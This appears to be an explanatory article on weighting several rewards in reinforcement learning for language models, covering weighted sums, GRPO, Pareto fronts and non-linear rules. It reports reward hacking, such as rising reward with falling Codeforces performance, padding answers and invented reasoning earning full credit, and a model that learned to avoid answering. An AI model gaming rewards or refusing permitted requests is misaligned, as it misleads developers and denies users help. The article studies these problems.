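# Equal and unequal weights when several rewards are combined in reinforcement learning

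## How several rewards become one training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use reinforcement learning in the late stages of training large language models and to train AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools, browsing websites or running code. They usually want several things from such a model. An answer should be correct, safe, readable and no longer than necessary, and each of these objectives can have its own reward. However, the common training algorithms use a single number per response. Developers therefore have to decide how to combine the rewards, and above all how much weight to give each one, and the simplest rule is to weight them all equally.

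### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has usually learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, in pretraining, and then to imitate curated answers, in supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that both stages reinforce every token of the training text equally. In reinforcement learning, the strength of the reinforcement depends on a score.

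In each round of training, the developers draw a batch of prompts, the policy samples one or more responses to each, and a scorer gives every response a reward. The algorithm then shifts the model's parameters towards the responses that scored well, and the next round starts from the updated policy. In REINFORCE, an early algorithm of this family, each response y to a prompt x contributes r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) to the update. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) gives the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the reward r(x,y) sets how far to move in that direction. A response with a reward of 2 contributes twice as much to the update as the same response would with a reward of 1.

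If all the rewards are positive, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including bad ones, and good responses gain only because they are pushed up more. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is roughly the policy's average score for that prompt. The result, called the advantage, is how much better a sampled response scored than the baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise without changing the expected update. Most recipes also include a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. This penalty has its own coefficient, so even training on one reward often involves a weighted trade-off.

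The scores come mainly from reward models and rule checks. A reward model is trained to score responses or actions. Traditionally, human labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers break the rankings into pairs. They then fit the reward model to these pairs, modelling the probability that the preferred response y_w beats the rejected response y_l as σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Many developers now have another AI model judge the responses. A rule check compares a final answer with the known solution, runs a program against its tests, or checks for required formatting.

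*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rule checks to reward answers in mathematics and code, and two trained reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

### The reward vector and the weighted sum

With K objectives, each response earns K scores, and the list (r1, r2, …, rK) is its reward vector. Turning that list into one number is called scalarisation. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, define it simply as a map from the vector to a single score. Older work on decisions with several objectives often speaks of a utility function instead. By far the commonest map is the weighted sum:

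R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + … + wK rK

When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, the coefficient on each reward is its nominal weight. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes such weights as the usual way to encode priorities. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) presents the weighted sum as a standard first step when a model has several rewards.

Keeping the rewards separate until they are summed is useful in practice because it is easier to write or train one checker for correctness and another for length than to specify a single reward that captures both. It has no theoretical advantage, since a weighted sum is just another single reward function, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) acknowledges.

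Rewards can also be combined without adding them. In *LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in many languages, a response gets a reward of 1 if it stays in the language of the question, follows the output format and gives the right answer, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues discuss conditioned rewards, which a response receives only if a more important reward has reached a threshold.

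Rules of this kind can give different average rewards to two models that a sum scores equally. Suppose that half of one model's responses pass both of two checks and the other half pass neither, while a second model's responses always pass exactly one. Under an equal sum, both models average 1 point. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the first averages 0.5 and the second 0. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally distinguishes applying the utility function to the average reward vector from applying it to each outcome before averaging. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum.

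Methods that use a weighted sum differ in where the weights come from. Equal weighting gives every reward the same nominal weight. DeepSeek did this when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, adding an accuracy reward and a format reward. Tuned weights are chosen by a developer, either by judgement or by trying several settings. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the example of Kimi k1.5, a Moonshot AI model whose training added a length reward to the main reward with an explicit weight. Equal and tuned weights are both fixed weights, because they stay the same throughout training.

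The weights can be learned from data. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* proposes fitting them to human preference data by logistic regression, so that the weighted sum of rewards predicts which of two responses people chose. Other methods use a network to produce a new set of weights for each prompt.

Adaptive weights change during training according to how each reward is progressing, because some objectives are quicker to learn than others. *SAW* (2026) reports a tool-calling experiment with equal weights in which the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticises fixed weights in general because objectives that have stopped improving keep their full share of the training effort.

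### A worked example

An agent might have to choose between two actions. A judge gives each action three scores from 0 to 1, for progress towards the goal, efficiency, and coherence with what the agent has done so far. Action A makes much more progress than action B, but it is less efficient and less coherent.

| | Progress | Efficiency | Coherence | Weights 1:1:1 | Weights 3:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
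| Action A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Action B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two columns divide each weighted total by the sum of the weights, which keeps the results on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, A gets (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.47 and B wins with (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57. If progress counts three times and the judge's scores stay the same, A wins with (2.7 + 0.2 + 0.3)/5 = 0.64 and B gets (1.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.54.

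The ranking of A and B switches when progress weighs 1.75 times as much as each of the other two objectives. A leads by 0.4 on progress and trails by a total of 0.7 on the others (0.4 and 0.3), and 1.75 × 0.4 = 0.7. Weights of 2:1:1 and 4:1:1 therefore rank the two actions the same way. A third action, C, with scores of (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), would lose to both A and B under any positive weights. Changing the weights changes the ranking of two actions only if each action scores higher on some objective and the change crosses a threshold such as 1.75.

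### The GRPO advantage

To see what a change of ranking does to the model, one has to follow the total into the update. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older and widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without it. The policy samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, the scorer gives them total rewards R_1 to R_G, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

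A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Here A_i is the advantage of response i and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. When the scorer judges only complete responses, every token in a response receives the same advantage. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change these probabilities too much in one update. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

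When a group consists of actions A and B, equal weights give B an advantage of +0.71 and A an advantage of −0.71, so training makes B more likely. Weights of 3:1:1 reverse the signs, so training on the same two samples with the same scores makes A more likely.

Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so the advantage doesn't change. Only the ratios between weights matter, and adding the rewards gives the same advantage as averaging them. Dividing by the standard deviation causes problems when the rewards differ in spread. Liu and colleagues devised GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, to counter one of these problems.

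### Pareto optimality

Action C was a bad choice whatever the weights, because A and B both beat it on every score. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no attainable outcome dominates it, which means that no objective can improve without another getting worse. The set of all such outcomes is the Pareto front. Of the three actions, only A and B are on the front. In research on language models, the outcomes compared are usually whole trained models, each represented by its average scores. For example, Lu, Wang and colleagues plot versions of a model by the accuracy, length and clarity of their solutions to mathematics problems.

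Pareto optimality rules out any policy that could do better on one reward without doing worse on another. It gives no reason to choose among the policies that remain, such as a terse model and a slightly more accurate one. Those policies form the Pareto front, and the weights determine which point on it is chosen, although on some fronts a weighted sum cannot reach every point.

### Reward hacking

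The scores being combined often fail to measure what they name, which leaves room for reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. When DeepSeek trained a model with its helpfulness reward model, the reward went up while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, went down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how each kind of scorer falls short. Reward models fitted to human preferences can score an authoritative tone or neat formatting too highly. Scores from AI judges reflect the judges' own blind spots. Rule checks are harder to fool about the final answer, but they usually ignore how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the full reward.

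Weights can also make the combined reward misleading when every component is accurate. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot's reward gives 1 for each. Equal weighting is harmless here because the values are close enough that it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms, though it does blur some distinctions. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the values are too far apart for equal weights. The robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), but the owner would rather have the kitchen clean (3 against 2.5).

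Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a policy may randomise freely, then for any two non-constant reward functions that rank policies differently, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. By this standard, almost any error in the weights is exploitable. The standard is severe because it counts any such change, even one that training is unlikely to find.

A milder failure can look like reward hacking. Lu and Jiang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, on mathematics using a plain weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Conciseness and clarity improved, but accuracy ended at 0.358, which was 0.149 below its peak during training. This can happen even if the model doesn't exploit a flaw in any of the rewards, because gains on two objectives can outweigh a loss on the third in the total. Whether it counts as hacking depends on whether the developers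 would have accepted the trade-off.

### What "better weights" can mean

The total reward cannot show which weights are better, because the weights define it. Suppose one developer trains with equal weights and another with 3:1:1, and both models reach the highest possible total under their own weights. Each model then scores at least as well as the other on the total it was trained on, but this doesn't show which model is more useful. Comparing them requires a measure that doesn't depend on the weights. For agents, the natural choice is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes, measured separately from the training reward. DeepSeek had such a separate measure in Codeforces, and without it the rising reward would have looked like an improvement.

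In the wider field of multi-objective decision-making, the standard for judging a policy is the user's own utility. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the final step of a project as helping the user select the policy that comes closest to that utility. Sometimes the weights come from outside, as when the objectives are quantities of goods and the weights are their market prices. If the prices are unknown during training, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends preparing a set of policies and choosing among them once the prices are known. Clarity and conciseness have no market price, so developers of language models have to choose a standard themselves.

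Many papers evaluate models by an average over several metrics, which is also a weighted sum and so isn't neutral. Averaging progress, efficiency and coherence ranks B above A for the same reason that equal weights did. Averaging five mathematics tests and one safety test gives mathematics five sixths of the total weight. Using success rate is a choice too, since it puts no value on speed or cost except where they determine whether the agent finishes. Success rate also tends to be more closely related to some rewards than to others, so a gain in it from putting more weight on progress is less surprising than a gain from putting more on coherence. A comparison avoids the question of how much each metric should count only when one model does at least as well as another on every metric and better on some.

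## What the theory of weighted sums says

If every weight is positive, the outcome with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal. Suppose that outcome z′ dominates outcome z. Then z′ is at least as good as z on every reward and better on at least one, so it has a larger weighted sum, and z cannot have the highest. The same argument applies to weights of 1:1:1, 3:1:1 or 100:1:1.

The guarantee fails when a weight is zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two of the available actions have rewards of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With weights of 1 and 0, these two tie, so training may settle on the first even though the second dominates it.

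An imperfect reward model can also turn a positive weight into a negative one. Suppose that a safety model favours refusals, so that its score equals true safety minus 0.3 times true helpfulness. If helpfulness and safety each get a weight of 0.5, the policy in effect maximises 0.35 × helpfulness + 0.5 × safety, and the guarantee still holds. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the coefficient on helpfulness becomes 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, and the policy gets a higher reward by being less helpful even where this does not improve safety. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves more generally that a policy that maximises a weighted sum of learned rewards is Pareto optimal for the true objectives if all the resulting coefficients on those objectives are positive. If one coefficient is slightly negative, the policy is still close to Pareto optimal.

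### Outcomes that no weights select

The converse doesn't hold, because some Pareto-optimal outcomes never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, scored for helpfulness and safety. The helpful response scores (1, 0), the safe response scores (0, 1) and the balanced response scores (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, their sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced response never has the highest sum. If it scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would have the highest sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

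With two objectives, all outcomes that have the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding the line outwards until it is about to leave the set of attainable outcomes. If the set is convex (has no dents), the line can touch any point on the Pareto front last, given the right slope. The line cannot touch a point inside a dent last at any slope, and the balanced response lies in a dent between the other two.

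*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows this failure in Deep-Sea Treasure, a small grid world where a submarine must balance a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. On a version with a concave front, a learner using weighted sums missed solutions in the dented regions. A learner using Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear rule, found several of these solutions but not the entire front.

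### What randomness changes

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. If it gives the helpful response half the time and the safe response the other half, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives than the balanced response's (0.4, 0.4). Always giving the balanced response is therefore no longer Pareto optimal once the comparison includes policies that choose at random, and maximizing a weighted sum correctly excludes it.

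A policy that gives response y_j with probability p_j has the average reward vector Σ p_j r(y_j). For any set of responses, the attainable averages are therefore all the mixtures of the individual reward vectors, and they form a convex set, meaning one with no dents. Tasks with many steps need a longer proof, which Lu, Herman and Yu gave in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Qiu and colleagues sharpened that result by showing that, if policies may randomise, the attainable averages form a convex polytope, which has flat sides, and the policies that maximise a weighted sum for some set of positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the same geometry for tasks that run indefinitely and count the average cost per step.

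No choice of weights can single out a policy between the ends of a flat side. With equal weights, every mixture of the helpful and the safe response has a weighted sum of 0.5, so an even mix is among the best policies but ties with always giving the helpful response. With a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness, the best policy always gives the helpful response.

For this reason Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall. The shortfall on an objective is the gap between the policy's average and the best average any policy attains on it. A policy that gives the helpful response with probability p, and otherwise the safe one, has averages of (p, 1 − p) and shortfalls of (1 − p, p). If λ is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − λ the weight on safety, the larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, so λ(1 − p) =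 (1 − λ)p, which gives p = λ. A developer who wants 70% helpful responses can set λ to 0.7.

### Averages and single responses

The even mix has a better average than the balanced response, but every user gets a lopsided answer from it. Half get an answer with no safety, and the other half get one with no helpfulness. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the developers care about the average rewards or each response.

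The order of scoring and averaging makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can for other functions, such as the product of the two rewards. Averaging the rewards before multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the even mix and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the balanced response, so the mix wins. Multiplying the rewards for each response before averaging gives 0 for the mix, because every response in it has a zero reward, and still 0.16 for the balanced response, so the balanced response wins. Research on multi-objective decisions calls the first result the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return.

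*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* illustrates the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, only the average journey time matters, because early days make up for late ones, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each day counts separately. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends using averages when one user runs the policy many times and the returns add up. It recommends using single outcomes when each run serves a different user, as with patients who each get one course of treatment. A chatbot's users mostly resemble the patients, because a needlessly cautious answer to one person doesn't make up for a dangerous answer to another.

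A model that receives all its rewards at the end of a response can be trained to value single outcomes without a new algorithm. The developer computes the product, or any other function, of each response's rewards and trains on the result. Agents that collect rewards step by step are harder to train this way, because the best next action can depend on what they have already earned. The survey gives an example in which the value of a run is the smaller of its two reward totals, and the agent must choose between an action worth (4, 4) and one worth (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should choose (4, 4), which makes the smaller total 7 instead of 3. If it has earned (5, 0), it should choose (0, 5), which makes the smaller total 5 instead of 4. Standard methods that estimate the value of a situation without using past rewards can't represent this choice.

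### Do fixed weights "provably" fail?

Papers on language models sometimes state the limits of weighted sums without these conditions. For example, Lu, Wang and colleagues write that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts" and therefore gives suboptimal results. They cite the survey and the practical guide, but both confine the failure to deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. According to the survey, if policies may randomise, a set of policies that maximise weighted sums is enough to construct the whole Pareto front. The construction mixes neighbouring policies from that set, and the survey credits it to Vamplew and colleagues (2009).

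Language models normally sample their responses, so the cited theorem doesn't cover them. It applies if a developer deploys a model that always outputs its most probable token, or if random choice is unacceptable. The practical guide gives the example of a dam whose controller must not have even a small chance of emptying the reservoir onto the town below. "Suboptimal" is also too strong, because a policy that maximises a positively weighted sum is Pareto optimal even when the front is non-convex. Missing other points on the front matters only to someone who wanted one of them.

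Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that sampling makes the mapping from a model's parameters to its average rewards highly non-linear and non-convex. It does, but the set of attainable averages can still be convex. For example, a model that turns three adjustable numbers into probabilities for three responses is non-linear in those numbers, yet it can get arbitrarily close to any mixture of the responses. Non-linearity can still make training stop at a poor policy, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent every mixture. The theorem about dents doesn't show how serious these optimisation and capacity problems are, so the proposed remedy, adaptive weights, needs to be tested experimentally.

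*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers rules that rank policies by their average rewards. It proves that a single reward function that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the averages. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the lowest average, counting how many averages reach a threshold, and maximising one average while keeping another above a threshold. The result counts against Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of one scalar reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is part of the same dispute.

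The theorem sets a strict standard, under which the reward function must rank every pair of policies correctly. If the function only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable one would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. Under their theorem, a developer can still score each complete response by its lowest reward. This is an ordinary scalar reward, but it ranks policies by the average of their lowest rewards instead of the lowest of their average rewards.

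### The optimum with a KL penalty

So far the policy has been free to go wherever the sum is highest. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model changes this. It is normally proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If β is its coefficient, the policy with the best trade-off is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(Σ w_i r_i(x,y) / β)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted sum. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) builds on this standard result. The balanced response now keeps some probability. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability and β is 0.1, equal weights give the helpful response a probability of 42%, the safe one 42% and the balanced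 one 16%. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, these become 79%, 11% and 11%.

The penalty thus removes the sudden switch at equal weights. A weight of 0.51 on helpfulness makes the helpful response only about 1.2 times as likely as the safe one. But the policy is Pareto optimal only if closeness to the reference model counts as another objective. With equal weights, its average rewards are about (0.48, 0.48), both slightly lower than the even mix's. The policy depends only on the ratio of the weights to β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards as GRPO does.

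The formula also shows how the weights combine specialised models. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) restates a result from Shi and colleagues (2024) for weights that sum to 1. It applies when each reward has its own optimal policy, all trained with the same reference model and the same β. The optimal policy for the weighted sum then gives each response a probability proportional to the product of its probabilities under those policies, each raised to the power of the corresponding weight. A response that the safety-only policy almost never gives stays rare under the combined policy unless safety has a small weight. Once the specialised policies exist, a developer can change the weights without training again.

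### When a change of weights matters

Moving from equal to unequal weights changes little if the two weighted sums rank responses in almost the same order. How similar the rankings are depends on how the rewards correlate. Suppose that each of K rewards has a standard deviation of 1 across the responses, and that every pair of rewards has the same correlation c. Let E be the equal average of the rewards and W a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. Then

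Var(E) = [1 + (K − 1)c] / K

Var(W) = (1 − c) Σ w_i² + c

Every reward has the same covariance with E, namely [1 + (K − 1)c] / K. Since the weights in W sum to 1, W has that covariance with E too, and it equals Var(E). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(E, W) = √( Var(E) / Var(W) ) = √( {[1 + (K − 1)c] / K} / {(1 − c) Σ w_i² + c} )

For weights of 3:1:1, which are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after rescaling, Σ w_i² is 0.44. The table shows the weighted sum's correlation with the equal average for these weights, for a more extreme set, and for a set that ignores two of the three rewards.

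| Correlation between rewards | Weights 3:1:1 | Weights 10:1:1 | Weights 1:0:0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| −0.4 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

If the rewards follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation also determines how often the two sums disagree about which of two random responses is better. For 3:1:1 they disagree on 9% of pairs when c is 0.5, on 16% when c is 0, and on 31% when c is −0.4. Tripling one weight therefore matters much more when the rewards conflict than when good responses tend to be good in every respect. With three rewards, c can't go below −0.5. At that limit the equal average is the same for every response, so it provides no training signal.

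The relevant correlation is among responses to the same prompt, because algorithms such as GRPO compare a response only with others in its group. A correlation pooled across prompts can be misleading. Easy prompts may produce answers that are correct, clear and short, while hard prompts produce answers that are none of these, so the rewards look strongly correlated even if correctness and brevity conflict on every prompt. The correlation can also fall during training. A model can often improve on every reward at first, but near the Pareto front it can only trade one reward off against another, and the weights determine which trade-offs it makes.

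The formula assumes that the rewards have equal spread. In practice, a correctness score and a length score may vary by very different amounts, and then equal weights don't give them equal influence. GDPO is meant to counter this problem.

### Equal weights in prediction

Psychologists have studied the same question. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews predictions of outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past data. An improper one uses weights chosen another way, such as equal weights on standardised measurements. The equal-weight models predicted better than human experts, and on new cases they often did about as well as models with fitted weights, or better. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, a problem equal weights avoid. For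 equal weights to work well, the main requirement is that each measurement counts in the right direction.

The composite-correlation formula explains much of this robustness. Measurements that predict the same outcome tend to correlate positively, and when they do, most sets of positive weights produce nearly the same ranking. The same applies to reward design when the rewards correlate positively and the developer has little data to estimate better weights from.

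But a predictor doesn't change the cases it scores, whereas training shifts a policy toward the responses with the highest scores. Two sums can agree closely over a whole population and still rank different responses first. In the example of the three responses, a sum with a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness and one with a weight of 0.49 have a correlation of 0.94, mainly because both put the balanced response last. A predictor could use either. Without a KL penalty, however, a policy trained on the first sum always gives the helpful response, and a policy trained on the second always gives the safe one.

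Optimisation can also destroy the correlation that made the weights unimportant. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be both more thorough and more accurate. But a policy rewarded for both qualities can learn to pad its answers, which raises the thoroughness score without raising the accuracy score. The students in Dawes's work could not change their test scores in response to the formula, so the analogy with prediction holds better when a policy stays close to its reference model.

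### What non-linear rules protect

In a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another at a constant rate. Developers who don't want that trade-off can use a non-linear rule, and the common ones differ in how much compensation they still allow.

The minimum, R = min(r1, …, rK), protects the worst-scoring objective, because raising any other reward adds nothing. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) connects this rule with planning under uncertainty. If each reward represents a different scenario and nobody knows which will occur, maximising the minimum guards against the worst case. The rule makes sense only if the rewards share a meaningful scale. If safety scores run from 0 to 1 and helpfulness scores from 0 to 10, the minimum will usually be the safety score, so helpfulness will have little effect.

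The product of the rewards, or its K-th root, protects against complete failure on any objective, since a single zero makes the whole reward zero. The same absolute gain counts for more when a score is low. Raising a reward from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the product by an eighth. Multiplying one of the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so the rewards don't need to be on the same scale. They must not be negative, however, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one.

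The weighted p-norm, which Xiong and Singh study for p ≤ 1, includes all these rules:

R = (Σ w_i r_i^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the weighted power mean is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes a weighted geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. The table compares a lopsided response with an even one under equal weights.

| Rule | Rewards (0.9, 0.2) | Rewards (0.5, 0.5) |
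|---|---|---|
| p = 1, average | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| p → 0, geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| p → −∞, minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 |

For values of p in between, the weights still affect the result, but a non-linear rule can reverse the ranking that the same weights give in a weighted sum. In the earlier example, with weights of 3:1:1 on progress, efficiency and coherence, action A scored 0.64 and action B scored 0.54. A geometric mean with the same weights puts B ahead, by 0.538 to 0.535, because A's low scores for efficiency and coherence reduce its result more.

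Xiong and Singh apply the p-norm to a policy's average rewards rather than to the rewards of each response. They define a set of acceptable averages and train the policy to approach it. This turns the non-linear problem into a series of weighted-sum problems, with weights that depend on the direction in which the policy currently falls short.

Tchebycheff scalarisation is similar to taking the minimum reward, but it measures how far each reward falls short of its best attainable level and prioritises the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as an input, tested several rules on tasks with strongly dented fronts. A smoothed version of Tchebycheff was the most robust, measured by how much of the space of possible outcomes its solutions dominated. Tchebycheff rules need an estimate of the best attainable scores, for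 which the benchmark used the best values seen so far in training.

Two further methods transform each reward and then add the results. The Inada Reward Transformation takes its name from conditions that economists impose on utility functions, under which the first slice of bread is worth far more than the hundredth. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, choose a threshold τ for a satisfactory score and a penalty factor b. In the version that worked best for them, a reward r becomes

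ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

With τ = 0 and b = 2, a score of −1 becomes −2, and an increase from 1 to 3 adds only 0.69 instead of 2. The transformation heavily penalizes scores below the threshold and gives diminishing returns for exceeding it.

The log-sigmoid transformation of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also has a threshold, but it comes from a probabilistic argument. As in reward-model fitting, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer a response with score r to a reference response with score r_ref. If "good" means preferred to the reference, then log σ(r − r_ref) is the log-probability that the response is good. The sum of these terms over several rewards is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect, if the judgements are independent given the prompt and the response. Adding the transformed rewards is therefore equivalent to multiplying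 probabilities, which preserves the requirement that a response be both helpful and harmless.

Two calculations in the paper show the size of the effect when the KL coefficient is 1. In the first, one response beats the reference with a probability of 0.99 and another with a probability of 0.999. Training on raw scores makes the slightly better response about 10 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was in the starting model. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. In the second calculation, one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have almost equal sums, so training on them doesn't favour either response. Training on transformed scores makes the response that does well on both properties about 1.8 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was in the starting model.

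### Experiments with non-linear rules

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger Gemma model judged the responses. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate on harmlessness was 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties.

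Setting the penalty factor back to 1 reduced harmlessness slightly and helpfulness severely, because the model began to avoid answering. Removing the diminishing returns made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from the steeper penalty for harmful responses. With b = 2, that penalty is the same as doubling the weight on harmlessness for every response below the threshold. Since the baseline used equal weights, the main comparison can't separate the effect of using a non-linear rule from the effect of giving harmlessness more weight.

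Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They trained a small PaLM 2 model on the same two objectives, tried nine weightings of the raw rewards, from 0.1 to 0.9 on helpfulness, and kept the best. They measured the share of responses that scored above the starting model's median on both objectives, according to a larger reward model that took no part in training. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. It also did better when, instead of training, they picked the best of up to 191 samples by the combined score. Picking from samples leaves little room for reward hacking, so they attribute that gain mainly to the joint requirement. The gap between trained policies was much larger far from the starting model, because those trained on raw scores had begun to exploit the reward models.

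The measure of success favours the log-sigmoid sum, which is designed for this joint requirement, while a weighted sum isn't. Even so, the result shows that none of the nine weightings could make up for the linear form of the rule. The best weight on helpfulness was 0.5 for picking from samples and 0.6 for training, so the best linear weights were close to equal. The developer still has to set priorities with the new method. Its terms have equal weights, but each reward needs a reference score, and a lower one makes that reward saturate sooner and shifts effort to the others. The researchers used a higher reference for helpfulness in training because the best linear weights had favoured helpfulness.

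In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, by contrast, the choice of rule made no detectable difference. Marcus Williams trained separate preference models for 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and compared seven ways of combining their scores: a weighted sum with fitted weights, the minimum, a soft minimum, the median, a low quantile, the geometric mean, and an average with a penalty for disagreement among the scores. When used to train GPT-2-medium, all seven produced models that GPT-4-Turbo judged much better than those trained with a single preference model, but the differences between the seven were indistinguishable from noise. The rules that Williams tested as predictors of people's choices between responses were also about equally accurate, even with larger preference models.

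Correlation between the rewards may explain part of the contrast. Several of the 12 principles were fairly strongly correlated, and an answer that is relevant, understandable and detailed will score well under almost any rule. But helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively correlated in the starting model that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used. The evaluations also differed. GPT-4-Turbo gave one overall verdict on each pair of responses, which could easily miss a change in the balance between principles, while the test of the log-sigmoid sum required success on both objectives at once.

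## Why equal weights do not give equal influence

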